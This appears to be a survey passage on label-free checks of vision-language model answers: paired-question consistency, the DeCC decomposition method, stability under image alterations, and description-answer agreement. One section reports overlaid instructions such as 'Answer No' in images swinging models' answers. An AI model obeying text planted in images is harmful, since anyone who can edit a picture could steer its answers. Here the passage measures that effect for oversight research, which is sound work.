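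Software can try to infer the relation when nobody has labelled it. Tascon-Morales and colleagues trained a language model on their 2,000 labelled pairs, and it identified the relation correctly 78.7% of the time. Its mistakes often involved negation, odd descriptions such as a cat typing a text message, and questions that refer to something in the image, such as "is this animal real?" Ray and colleagues trained a checker to classify pairs of answers as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. It was 90% accurate on program-generated pairs, but only 64% accurate once they mixed in human-written questions. In one of their examples, the checker classified the answer "street" as consistent with a man wearing sneakers, although the two are unrelated.

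At these error rates, many of the contradictions the software reports could be false alarms. If 10% of a model's answer pairs are contradictory, and a checker correctly classifies 80% of both contradictory and compatible pairs, it will flag 8% of all pairs correctly and 18% wrongly.

Even a correct report of a contradiction doesn't show which answer to change. Tascon-Morales and colleagues used their relation model to find inconsistent pairs of yes/no answers from LXMERT, a vision-language model, and reversed one answer in each pair. Reversing the second answer raised consistency from 76% to 88% but cut accuracy from 75% to 66%. Reversing the first answer lowered both figures. An overseer can avoid this problem by withholding or checking both answers when they contradict each other, but this sets aside some correct answers.

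### ConVBench

Most of these experiments used models from 2020 or earlier. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ConVBench, a set of 686 images with two related questions each. The questions cover actions, difficult counting, spatial layout, causes and intentions, common sense, and time. A vision-language model wrote the question pairs, and people checked them all and corrected or discarded the faulty ones. In one example, a model says that a batter has hit the ball and then that the ball is flying towards the batter.

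Jing and colleagues call a model consistent on a pair if it answers both questions correctly or both incorrectly. Their stricter measure, robust accuracy, requires both answers to be correct. Subtracting robust accuracy from consistency gives the share of pairs on which both answers were wrong. The table shows the results in per cent for six of the models.

| Model | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
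|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.0 | 5.7 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8 | 4.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.1 | 12.0 | 28.8 |
| InternVL3-9B | 40.1 | 15.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8 | 20.6 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 4.4 | 57.7 | 37.9 |

GPT-4.1 did best on both measures, but it still got exactly one question right in almost a quarter of the pairs. These figures imply it answered about 83% of the individual questions correctly. If its mistakes on the two questions had been independent and equally common, it would have been consistent on about 71% of pairs. It was consistent on 77%, so being right about one question made it only slightly more likely to be right about the other. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

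DeepSeek-VL2-tiny shows why this kind of consistency needs to be reported with a second measure. Its consistency score of 62% was about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it got both questions right in only 4% of pairs. It answered about 23% of the individual questions correctly, which is worse than guessing between two options. Many of its replies may have been in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

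An overseer without labels couldn't calculate either score. The overseer also couldn't always find the contradictions by comparing the answers, although the benchmark describes the questions as logically equivalent. Under its instructions for writing the pairs, the second answer should be hard to infer from the first without the image, which is the opposite of Goel and colleagues' requirement. The baseball example also works in only one direction. A ball that the batter has hit should be moving away, but a missed ball that has already passed the batter is also moving away. The answers "not hit" and "away" may therefore both be true.

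### Decompose and Compare Consistency

Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024), in *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, avoid having to know the relation between each sub-question and the main question. Their method, DeCC, uses the sub-answers to produce a second answer to the main question, and then checks whether the two main answers match. It works as follows:

1. The model under test answers the question directly.
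2. Another vision-language model, or the same one, looks at the image and breaks the question into simpler sub-questions.
3. The model under test answers each sub-question.
4. A model works out an answer to the original question from the sub-questions and their answers.
5. DeCC accepts the direct answer if it matches the worked-out answer and rejects it otherwise.

In step 4, Yang and colleagues tried both the model under test and a separate language model without access to the image. The model under test can use the image to fill gaps in the sub-answers, but it may also be biased towards its earlier answer. In one example, it correctly identified some birds as geese when answering a sub-question, but still repeated its wrong direct answer. The text-only model used the sub-answer and reached a different answer, so DeCC rejected the direct one.

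A third version of DeCC uses both models. If they lead to different verdicts, the method asks more sub-questions and has each model reason again. If the models now agree, DeCC accepts their verdict. If neither has changed its verdict, DeCC follows the text-only model, on the grounds that it is less biased towards the direct answer. If both have changed, DeCC follows the model that can see the image, because its verdict would probably not have changed without good reason.

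None of this requires correct answers, but Yang and colleagues needed them to measure how well it worked. They tested three models on six sets of questions, including college-level subjects, mathematics with diagrams and common-sense questions about photographs. One measure was the Brier score,

BS = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − Aᵢ)²,

where Rᵢ is 1 if the method accepts answer i and 0 if it rejects it, and Aᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Because both values are 0 or 1, the score is simply the share of wrong verdicts: correct answers that the method rejected and wrong answers that it accepted.

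The table compares DeCC with two other label-free methods. One rejects an answer if too many of four rewordings of the question produce a different answer. The other rejects an answer if the model gave it a low probability. The column for accepting every answer follows from the models' accuracy. All figures are percentages of wrong verdicts, averaged over the six sets, so lower is better.

| Model | Accept everything | Rewordings | Answer probability | Best version of DeCC |
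|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.1 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| Idefics2-8B | 40.2 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |

DeCC had the fewest wrong verdicts for all three models, but it still misjudged between 27% and 31% of answers. Its advantage was smallest for InternVL, the most accurate model. For that model, the rewording test did no better than accepting every answer, and DeCC did only slightly better than using the model's own probabilities.

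Yang and colleagues also calculated effective reliability, which adds one point for accepting a correct answer, subtracts one for accepting a wrong answer and gives zero for a rejection. Idefics2 would have scored 19.6 out of a maximum of 100 if it had answered everything. DeCC raised this to 27.0, compared with 21.5 for the best of the other methods. DeCC also raised InternVL's score from 35.8 to 41.3, but this was only 0.7 points higher than the score obtained using the model's own probabilities.

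DeCC worked best with the text-only reasoner for LLaVA, the combination for Idefics2 and the model under test for InternVL. For InternVL, the text-only reasoner gave 33.8% wrong verdicts after one round of sub-questions, which is worse than accepting every answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of their own sub-answers. Someone without labelled data would have only that suggestion to guide their choice of version, so the table's last column is probably optimistic.

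Sub-questions help most when the direct answer came from a guess or faulty reasoning. They help less when the model misreads the image, because the same model answers the sub-questions. A model that doubled every height in the bar chart from earlier would also double them in its sub-answers, and DeCC would accept the wrong total.

The method also takes longer than answering directly. On one set of common-sense questions, Idefics2 took 0.22 seconds to answer directly, four rewordings took 4.8 seconds, and the combined version of DeCC averaged 6.9 seconds. Writing the sub-questions took most of that time, but a tester can reuse them for other models.

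## Does the answer survive a harmless change to the image?

An overseer can also keep the question fixed and alter the image. To check a model's answer that a van is white, the overseer might shift the photograph by four pixels, shrink it by a tenth or compress it, and ask for the van's colour each time. A short program can make dozens of altered copies.

### When an alteration stops being harmless

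An alteration can be harmless for one question and not for another about the same picture.

| Alteration | Harmless for | Can change the correct answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the image so that the strip leaving one side reappears on the other | What colour is the van? | How many dogs are there? (A dog at the edge may now appear in two pieces.) |
| Cropping a thin border | Is there a dog? | What is at the far left? |
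| Shrinking or blurring | Is it day or night? | What does the small print say? |
| Rotating | What colour is the arrow? | Which way is the arrow pointing? |
| Restyling, for example as greyscale | Is this a kitchen? | What colour is the door? |
| Writing text on the image | Is there a dog? | What text is in the picture? |

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested how rotating an image affects answers. They used a language model to separate questions that depend on orientation, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?", from those that don't, and then rotated the images in steps of 30°. Answers to the orientation questions changed much more often, and many of those changes may have been correct. But a considerable number of answers to the other questions also changed, even though rotation doesn't affect their correct answers.

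Testers can avoid the problem by using only edits that can't move anything in the image. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, this way on 100 photographs. Blurring changed 8.0% of its answers and compression 7.4%, while changes to brightness or contrast altered at most 1.8%. But blur can erase a detail that the question asks about. *UHP Detection* (2026) scores the structural similarity of the original and edited images, but because the score covers the whole picture, a smudged decimal point on a price tag would barely lower it.

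MetaRA, the testing framework by Xu and colleagues, mirrors images that contain a lot of text, an edit that is hard to call harmless. When the researchers asked for the title of a mirrored book, *Vermont Beautiful*, the model answered "TNOMREV LUFITUAEB". MetaRA counts this as a failure, although the model copied the letters in the order they appeared in the mirrored image.

The table gives MetaRA's average failure rates, in per cent, for questions that need outside knowledge and for questions about text in the image.

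| Alteration | Knowledge questions | Text questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, slight rotation, scaling | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Changes to individual objects (mirroring, for text-heavy images) | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| New style or background | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Added text | 5.8 | 13.5 |

MetaRA also rewords the question each time it edits the image, so some of these failures may come from the new wording.

### Hiding the background

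An early test of this kind, in *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022), kept the objects that a question mentions and blurred the background at three strengths, replaced it with a flat colour or cropped it away. The six models tested gave the same answer before and after the change in 79–84% of cases. LXMERT performed best overall but was the least consistent on this test, slightly behind a basic model that used no pre-trained image component.

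People were consistent on 89% of these pairs, compared with 97% when the researchers reworded the question. The background had probably helped them too, so hiding it probably wasn't entirely harmless. Removing distractions can also help a model. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) replaced the irrelevant parts of high-resolution images with white, and every model they tested became more accurate.

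CARETS relies on existing records of where each object is. An overseer who has these records could answer many of the simpler questions without the model.

### Twenty-seven alterations of each image

Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of every image:

- eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, with wrap-around
- eight versions with 4 to 16 pixels added to or cropped from every side
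- one version shrunk to 90%, and two more with a black or white border to restore the original size
- two rotations, 30° each way
- six versions with a short text in red near the centre, such as "Answer 'No'".

They measured stability by the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of versions, including the original, on which the model gives answer a. If the model says "yes" to all 28 versions, H is 0 and the researchers call the image stable. With one "no", H is 0.15 (using natural logarithms), and with 14 of each it is 0.69. A flip rate would treat the last two cases alike.

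The main dataset, NaturalBench, has 7,600 question–image pairs. Each question comes with two images that have different answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the image. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that a picture showed two monarch butterflies, but gave the opposite answer after the picture was shifted by two pixels. The table shows the percentage of images for which at least one altered version changed the model's answer. The figures for Gemini and GPT-4o cover only 560 images.

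| Alteration (versions) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3.5 | InternVL | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift (8) | 17 | 24 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Pad or crop (8) | 17 | 21 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| Shrink (1) | 8 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Shrink and add border (2) | 9 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Rotate (2) | 17 | 30 | 14 | 27 | 21 | 16 | 15 |
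| Overlaid text (6) | 25 | 28 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 41 | 92 |
| Any (27) | 36 | 52 | 23 | 36 | 32 | 49 | 93 |

The kind of question also mattered. On another dataset, shifts affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the overall scene. Rotation affected 26% of its answers about documents, where tilted text is harder to read.

### How the number of versions affects the flip rate

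The rows of the table aren't directly comparable, because some alterations had more chances to change an answer. Shrinking changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers and shifting changed 6%. But each image was shifted eight times, so shifting affected twice as many images as shrinking did.

Over all 27 versions, about 7% of the altered inputs changed this model's answer, and 36% of images were affected at least once. If each version had changed the answer with probability 0.07, independently of the others, the share of images affected would have been

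1 − 0.93²⁷ ≈ 0.86.

The actual share is far lower, so the changes cluster on certain images. Almost two-thirds of images had no changed answers, and the rest averaged about five out of 27. Wani and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in Qwen3-VL-2B. With about 24 edits per image, 7.9% of edits changed the answer and 37.6% of images were affected, compared with the 86% that independence would again predict.

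Clustering helps an overseer because it separates a minority of unstable answers from the rest. But a single randomly chosen edit would have changed the answer on only 7% of images, about a fifth of the number where at least one of the 27 edits did.

### When the alteration is an instruction

GPT-4o's 93% comes almost entirely from overlaid text. Its answers changed on 34% of the images with text, compared with 8% for each of the other alterations, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Two of the six texts were instructions to answer "Maybe" or "I don't know". A model that followed either one would count as unstable on nearly every yes/no question, even if it interpreted the image correctly.

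These texts can also correct an answer. When the right answer was yes, the text "Answer 'No'" cut accuracy from 73% to 52%, while "Answer 'Yes'" raised it to 81%.

Wani and colleagues separated the effect of an overlaid instruction from the effect of covering part of the picture. An empty box changed 4.3% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, a box of random characters changed 6.4%, and a box naming an option the model hadn't chosen changed 19.2%. An overseer should therefore report results for overlaid instructions separately. They show whether someone could manipulate the model by putting text in a picture, but they reveal little about how reliably it perceives images.

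### Why a few pixels matter

Most vision-language models cut an image into small squares, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and convert each square into a unit called a token. If the image shifts slightly, a letter that fitted inside one square may straddle two. Padding and scaling can also change the number of tokens, or make the model shrink a large image to fit its input limit.

Schild and de Melo compared these causes in ten models by enlarging images or placing them on a larger white canvas. Adding white space in one direction lowered accuracy by 5–18%. Adding it in both directions lowered accuracy by at most 10%, even though this produces more tokens. They conclude that unusual image shapes do more harm than extra blank area.

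They also found that many wrong answers were unstable. Llama-3.2-11B got about half of the questions wrong on the original images, but it got only 11.4% wrong in every version. The researchers infer that few errors come from a basic inability to reason. The number of versions weakens that inference, because a model guessing among four options would be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

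### Stable answers, shifting representations

A model can give the same answer after an image is edited even when its internal representation of the image, a long list of numbers, has changed a lot. Wani and colleagues measured how similar these lists were before and after an edit. On a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, the average was 0.99 for shifts, 0.96 for rotations and 0.87 for overlaid instructions. They also measured the change while the model wrote a free answer, and found that instructions moved the representation 78% as far as switching to an unrelated image would. The model still kept its choice of option in 81% of these cases.

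This drift doesn't make the answer wrong. Added text is new content, so the representation should change, and free-form answers can differ only in wording. An overseer may find it more useful to track the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the chosen option and the runner-up. If the margin shrinks after an edit, the next edit may change the answer.

Researchers disagree on whether the size of the change inside the model helps reveal that an answer has flipped. Rosenfeld and colleagues found larger changes when the answer flipped. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the changes were almost equal in size whether or not the answer flipped, but differed in direction.

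### Are stable answers more often correct?

Rosenfeld and colleagues also had a language model reword each question in ten ways and translate it into 11 languages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of the original NaturalBench questions correctly. The table shows, for each set of changes, how accurate the model was when its answer stayed the same.

| Answer unchanged by | Share of questions (%) | Accuracy (%) |
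|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 67 | 85 |
| Image alterations | 71 | 88 |
| Translations | 61 | 87 |
| Rewordings and image alterations | 55 | 89 |
| All three | 43 | 91 |

These figures imply an accuracy of only about 56% on questions where altering the image changed the answer. (If 64% of answers were stable, as the flip rates above suggest, rather than 71%, the accuracy would be 62%.) Since most NaturalBench questions have two possible answers, this is not far above guessing. But 36% to 40% of the model's wrong answers stayed the same under every image alteration. Requiring all three kinds of stability left fewer errors among the accepted answers, but it rejected 57% of all answers, and more than two-thirds of those rejected were correct.

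The model's confidence already provided much of this information, since it correlated at 0.76 with stability under image alterations. An overseer who can see the model's probabilities may therefore gain little from running 27 more queries. Stability under rewording correlated at only 0.26 with stability under image alterations, so the two tests flag partly different answers.

Some commercial models don't output their probabilities, and testing them repeatedly costs money. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore tried to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash was right from the stability of smaller open models on the same questions. They trained a simple classifier on three-quarters of the data and tested it on the rest. It picked out 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it picked were correct. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence found only 21% of the correct ones at the same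 precision.

Accepting every answer would have given 82% accuracy, so the classifier cut the error rate among accepted answers from 18% to 8%, but it accepted only about 36% of answers. It probably works because questions that make small models change their answers also tend to be hard for large ones. If so, it would miss mistakes that only the large model makes. Training it also required correct labels, so an overseer without any would have to use a classifier trained on similar questions.

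### Larger and newer models

Larger models aren't reliably more stable. In the Rosenfeld study, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL was more stable than the 3B version. Wani and colleagues found the opposite in three other families. Gemma-3-12B, for example, was more accurate than Gemma-3-4B (53% versus 47%), but a larger share of images were affected by at least one edit (67% versus 47%). The most stable of their eight models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, was the least accurate, at 33%.

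Jung and colleagues tested two leading models of 2026 on physics questions with diagrams, making each image slightly brighter or darker. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 9.6% of questions and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%, compared with 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A question probably counts as changed if any of several random brightness adjustments altered the answer, so these rates aren't comparable with rates for a single edit.

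The size of the effect is still surprising, because *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that changes to geometry and resolution usually do more damage than changes to brightness. The effect may be this large because the models reasoned at length before answering. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B generated the same text for two nearly identical images until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and the two responses then reached different conclusions. Such splits mostly happened where the model gave two words similar probabilities.

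Many of the answers that Claude Opus 4.8 changed were originally correct. It answered 91.8% of the original questions correctly, so at most 8.2% of its original answers were wrong. It changed 21.7% of its answers, so at least 13.5% of its original answers were correct but changed. An overseer who rejected every unstable answer would have rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

A model's answer about a medical scan can change when only the order of the images does. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the images in MRI scans changed GPT-5.4's answer about whether a lesion was on the left, the right or both sides in 22–28% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 10–14%. The answers should have stayed the same, because by the usual display convention each image shows the patient's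 left and right in the same places whatever the order.

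## Does the model's description of an image agree with its answers about it?

An overseer can also ask the model to describe the image, then compare the description with the model's answers. A detailed description makes dozens of claims, so it gives the overseer many chances to find a contradiction. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaVA-7B described a picture as showing a man in a dinosaur costume but, when asked whether a human was playing the dinosaur, answered "No, they are dinosaurs".

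### Two ways to make the comparison

Suppose an overseer asks the model how many chairs are at the table in a photograph of a kitchen that the overseer can't see. The model answers "two". In a separate conversation, the model describes the same photograph: "A small kitchen with four chairs around a wooden table. A red kettle stands on the stove, and a clock hangs on the wall."

In a claim check, a program splits the model's description into single claims, then gives the model the image and asks a yes/no question about each claim.

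| Question | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Are there four chairs at the table? | No |
| Is the table wooden? | Yes |
| Is there a kettle on the stove? | Yes |
| Is the kettle red? | Yes |
| Is there a clock on the wall? | No |

The model's short answers contradict its description about the chairs and the clock, so in each case either the description or the short answer is wrong.

In a text-only check, the overseer gives the description to a language model that can't see the image and asks it the original question. The language model answers "four", which contradicts the answer "two". If the overseer had asked whether the window was open, the language model should have replied that the description doesn't include that information. DeCC, the method that breaks a question into sub-questions, also uses a text-only model, but in this check the model works from a description written without knowledge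 of the question.

The claim check casts doubt on the clock even though nobody asked about it. The text-only check tests only one answer, but that answer can depend on reasoning about several details at once. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a text-only model correctly answered over 75% of a set of visual reasoning questions from descriptions by the two largest Qwen2.5-VL models.

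### How often do they conflict?

Early work on this question tested unified models, which can describe images, answer questions about them, locate objects and generate pictures. Maharana, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models*, took a correct caption and a correct answer that shared a word, such as "keyboard". They replaced the word in both with a plausible wrong one, such as "laptop", and checked which version of each the model assigned a higher likelihood. A model was consistent if "keyboard" scored higher in both the caption and the answer, or "laptop" did in both.

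The CocoCon dataset has 1,500 samples and 4,789 sets of replacements. With the hardest replacement for each sample, the largest OFA model's captions and answers were consistent 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the largest Unified-IO model. In one case, Unified-IO preferred a caption in which a cat was eating a rabbit, but answered "bird" when asked what the cat was eating.

The models were consistent mostly because they were accurate. When Unified-IO made a mistake in one task, it rarely made the same mistake in another. Maharana and colleagues consider this a weakness, because they think a unified model should interpret an image the same way in every task, even when its interpretation is wrong. But this helps an overseer, because mistakes that differ between tasks produce contradictions.

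Zhang and colleagues compared models' written answers with their written descriptions. Their benchmark, ConBench, has 1,000 images, each with a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question and a short-answer question about the same fact. Fourteen models answered the questions and described the images. GPT-4 then read each description and judged whether the model's answers agreed with it. Average agreement ranged from 38% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 62% for GPT-4o.

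More accurate models gave answers that agreed more with their own descriptions, with correlations above 0.85. But these correlations compare whole models, so they don't show that agreement can identify which of a model's answers are correct. Across question formats, agreement and accuracy moved in opposite directions. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 58% on yes/no questions to 66% on short-answer questions, while its accuracy on the simplest category of questions fell from 89% to 64%. Agreement was lowest for yes/no questions and highest for short-answer questions in 11 of the 14 models.

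The agreement rates probably exaggerate how often models contradict themselves. Zhang and colleagues told the judge, GPT-4, to reply only "yes" or "no", so it had no way to indicate that a description didn't address the question. GPT-4o's scores imply that about 21% of its yes/no answers were wrong, but the judge marked 42% as disagreeing with the description. At least about half of the reported conflicts must have involved correct answers. In those cases, the description may have been wrong or may have left out the relevant fact.

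### Which side is more often right?

When a model's description of an image conflicts with its short answer to a question about it, several studies suggest that the short answer is more likely to be right. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B write 500 descriptions and then asked it whether each object it had named was in the image. It answered no about 10% of the time, and the combined scores of three object-detection programs mostly supported those answers.

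A likely reason is that each word of a long description depends partly on the words before it. A model that has described a living room may add a potted plant because living rooms often have one. Sun and colleagues found that errors were more common towards the end of another model's descriptions. When they removed the image, the probabilities of many words in a LLaVA description hardly changed.

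Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, checked by hand how often a model's short answers about claims in its own descriptions were right. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages.

| Short answer | Objects | Relations between objects | Attributes, such as colour or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" was right | 94 | 77 | 80 |
| "Yes" was right | 97 | 74 | 82 |

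If these figures are typical, an overseer should usually believe the denial when a model denies an object it has described. When the model denies a relation it has described, such as a lamp standing on a table, the description is right almost a quarter of the time. But the researchers checked only 100 questions per model, so each figure in the table is based on about 17 questions on average.

The claim check also misses many invented objects (hallucinations). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs whose objects were already known, then asked it about each object it had invented. At first, 14.3% of the objects it named were inventions. Deleting the ones it denied reduced this to 9.3%. For every 1,000 objects named, the model denied about 55 of its 143 inventions and confirmed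 about 88, or roughly six in ten.

Chen, Yang and colleagues asked only about invented objects, so their figures don't show how many real objects the model would also have denied. If it had denied 100 of the 1,000 objects, the rate that Sun and colleagues found, then 45 of those denials would have been wrong, far more than the 6% in the hand check. The comparison is rough because the studies picked out objects differently, but it suggests that denials may be less reliable than the hand check implies.

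A model's short answers can wrongly confirm an absent object or deny a present one. *CAST* (2026) reports both errors for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a photograph. The model answered yes for 274 of 1,500 absent objects and no for 140 of 1,500 present ones. *GEASS* (Li and Zhang, 2026) tested four small models from newer families on POPE, and the models missed between 17% and 22% of the objects present in one set of photographs. A model should deny fewer of the objects it has just described, because those are probably easier for it to detect.

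If a model tends to say yes, its denials are more informative than its confirmations. *VaPR* (2025) found this tendency in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, but training them on pairs of better and worse responses shifted their answers towards "no". An overseer therefore can't assume that a denial is equally informative before and after such training.

Models sometimes answer questions more accurately from their own description of an image than from the image itself. Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Caption This, Reason That*, showed models computer-generated objects in one of four corners of a plain background and asked about the objects' types and locations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 44% of the basic location questions correctly from the images and 73% from its own descriptions alone. Its accuracy on object type was about the same either way (84% and 85%). Weng and colleagues report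 similar gains for GPT-4o and a much larger Qwen model, and conclude that the models often detect the necessary details but fail to use them when reasoning directly from images.

Whether to trust the model's description or its short answer therefore seems to depend on what the question requires. A description can include an object that isn't in the image, and a direct question may reveal the error. But when a question requires comparing several positions, the short answer can be wrong even if the description gets every position right. The evidence for trusting short answers also comes mostly from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model.

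### What training on the gap achieved

Han and colleagues also used the conflicts to train models. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote three descriptions of each of 50,000 photographs, and the researchers asked it whether each object it had named was present. They trained it to prefer descriptions with fewer "no" answers. They did much the same with 18,000 questions about images, using GPT-4 to split the responses into claims. No person or outside model judged whether the claims were true.

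On AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, the share of descriptions containing an invented object fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the starting figure as 29.4%.) The trained model still mentioned about half the objects in the images, nearly as many as before. Its overall score on yes/no questions rose from 74.7 to 85.2. But the same method barely helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose hallucination rate fell only from 26.6% to 25.2%.

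LLaVA's accuracy on questions about relations fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. It confirmed more of the true relations than before, but also many more false ones.

The ranking penalises every denied claim and gives no credit for extra correct ones, so a model can do better by making fewer claims. When Han and colleagues also required the preferred description to make at least as many claims as the rejected one, the trained model mentioned 57.8% of the objects instead of 50.2%. However, 25.9% of its descriptions then contained something invented.

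### Mistakes that appear in both

Training did not fix some perception errors. For a parking meter that charged $4 an hour, the original model gave $4.20 and the trained one gave $7.23. Both models failed to count a group of oysters. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a significant portion of hallucinations, because the model checking the claims has the same limited abilities as the model that made them.

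Descriptions and short answers both depend on the model's visual encoder, the part that converts the image into numbers. If the encoder loses the digits on a parking meter, asking about them again won't recover them. The model that doubled every height in the bar chart would also pass both checks.

Zhang and colleagues found that models gave the same wrong answer to the multiple-choice and short-answer versions of a question in at most 0.5% of cases. The true rate of shared mistakes is probably higher, because a wrong short answer can match a multiple-choice answer only if it is one of the options.

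An overseer can have a different model check the claims, which should catch some mistakes that the original model would repeat. Han and colleagues compare their method, in which the model checks itself, with RLAIF-V, which trains a model using a larger model's judgments of its claims. The model trained with RLAIF-V hallucinated in more of its descriptions (16.4%, compared with 10.3% for the self-checking model) but in fewer of its answers to 96 difficult questions (32.3%, compared with 44.8%).

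### When the description leaves something out

A description that doesn't mention a window is compatible with any answer about the window. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much descriptions omit, using 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. A text-only model answered the questions from each vision-language model's descriptions, and could choose "cannot answer from the caption" on all but the yes/no questions.

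GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the images, but the text-only model scored about nine points lower using GPT-5's descriptions. The gap was 16 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. For GPT-5, a text-only check would fail to reproduce correct answers to at least 9% of all the questions, while only about 2% of the direct answers were wrong. An overseer who rejected every answer that the description didn't support would reject at least four correct answers for each wrong one.

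Giving the text-only model a "can't answer" option removes many, but not all, of these false alarms. When Yang, Liu and colleagues gave their text-only model no description, it still answered about 7% of the time.

Increasing the average description length from 21 to 317 words raised scores by about 34 points, but a further increase to 471 words added less than half a point. Giving the models a list of topics to cover made the descriptions less useful, because the models tended to fill in the list with brief, formulaic phrases. The kind of image also mattered, as GPT-5's descriptions lost 5 points on shopping pages and 14 on scenes a robot might encounter.

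The overseer could instead ask for a description that covers the subject of the question, as Weng and colleagues did when they asked for each object's type and location. But if the request reveals the question itself, the model may answer it in the description, and the comparison becomes little more than a rewording test. A detailed description also doesn't prove that the model used the image, since some models describe images they were never given.

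### Feeding the description back to the model

Asking for the description and the answer in the same conversation may change the answer. Li and Zhang gave models the image together with descriptions the models had written of it. On HallusionBench, a set of questions that includes visual illusions, this lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 51.3% for a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 66.7% to 59.9% for InternVL3-8B.

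Giving models a description of the image improved their answers about the overall scene but made their answers about small details worse. Across four models, 14% to 21% of the detail answers that were correct without a description became wrong with one. In one example, a model could identify the colour of the cap on a milk jug, but not after it received a description that didn't mention the cap.

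Li and Zhang traced this to attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. In InternVL2-8B, adding the description reduced the image's share of attention from 62% to 47%. Accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points when the description contained the fact being asked about, but accuracy on detail questions fell by 10 to 15 points when it omitted that fact. Neutral text of the same length lowered accuracy much less, and shifting attention back to the image restored much of the lost accuracy.

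Descriptions from another model can be more helpful. In *EgoExo-Next* (2026), models had to choose which of several pictures showed what would happen next. Adding Qwen2.5-VL-72B's descriptions of the candidate pictures improved results in 34 of 40 combinations of model and setting.

A wrong description can also lead a model to give a wrong answer that agrees with it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that models given a wrong caption mostly accepted it and gave consistent but incorrect responses. The overseer can avoid this by asking for the description and the answer in separate conversations.

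The same problem affects attempts to correct a description with the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues picked out words that the model had given a probability below 0.85, asked it whether those things were in the picture, and had it rewrite the description using its answers. For LLaVA-NeXT-34B, average agreement on ConBench rose from 48% to 57%. Almost all the gain came from yes/no questions, where agreement rose from 46% to 69%, while agreement with short answers fell by about a point. The new descriptions may therefore match the model's yes/no answers better without being any more accurate.

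## How well does agreement predict that an answer is correct?

An overseer who finds no contradictions among a model's answers must still decide whether to accept them. Researchers have measured how often answers that agree are correct, first on photographs and later, more precisely, on charts.

### Withholding the least stable answers

Khan and Fu, in *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024), used agreement to decide which answers a model should withhold. They had in mind commercial models that users can query but can't look inside. Their method works as follows:

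1. The model under test answers a question about an image.
2. A small second model receives the image and this answer, and writes new questions that should have the same answer.
3. The model under test answers the new questions.
4. The score is the share of new questions that get the original answer.

The second model writes new questions without seeing the original. If the original question was about a van and the answer was "white", the second model might ask about a white wall instead. Khan and Fu acknowledge that many of the new questions aren't true rewordings, so a changed answer isn't always a contradiction, but they found the score informative anyway. The score was also informative when the model under test had 11 billion parameters and the question writer had only 200 million.

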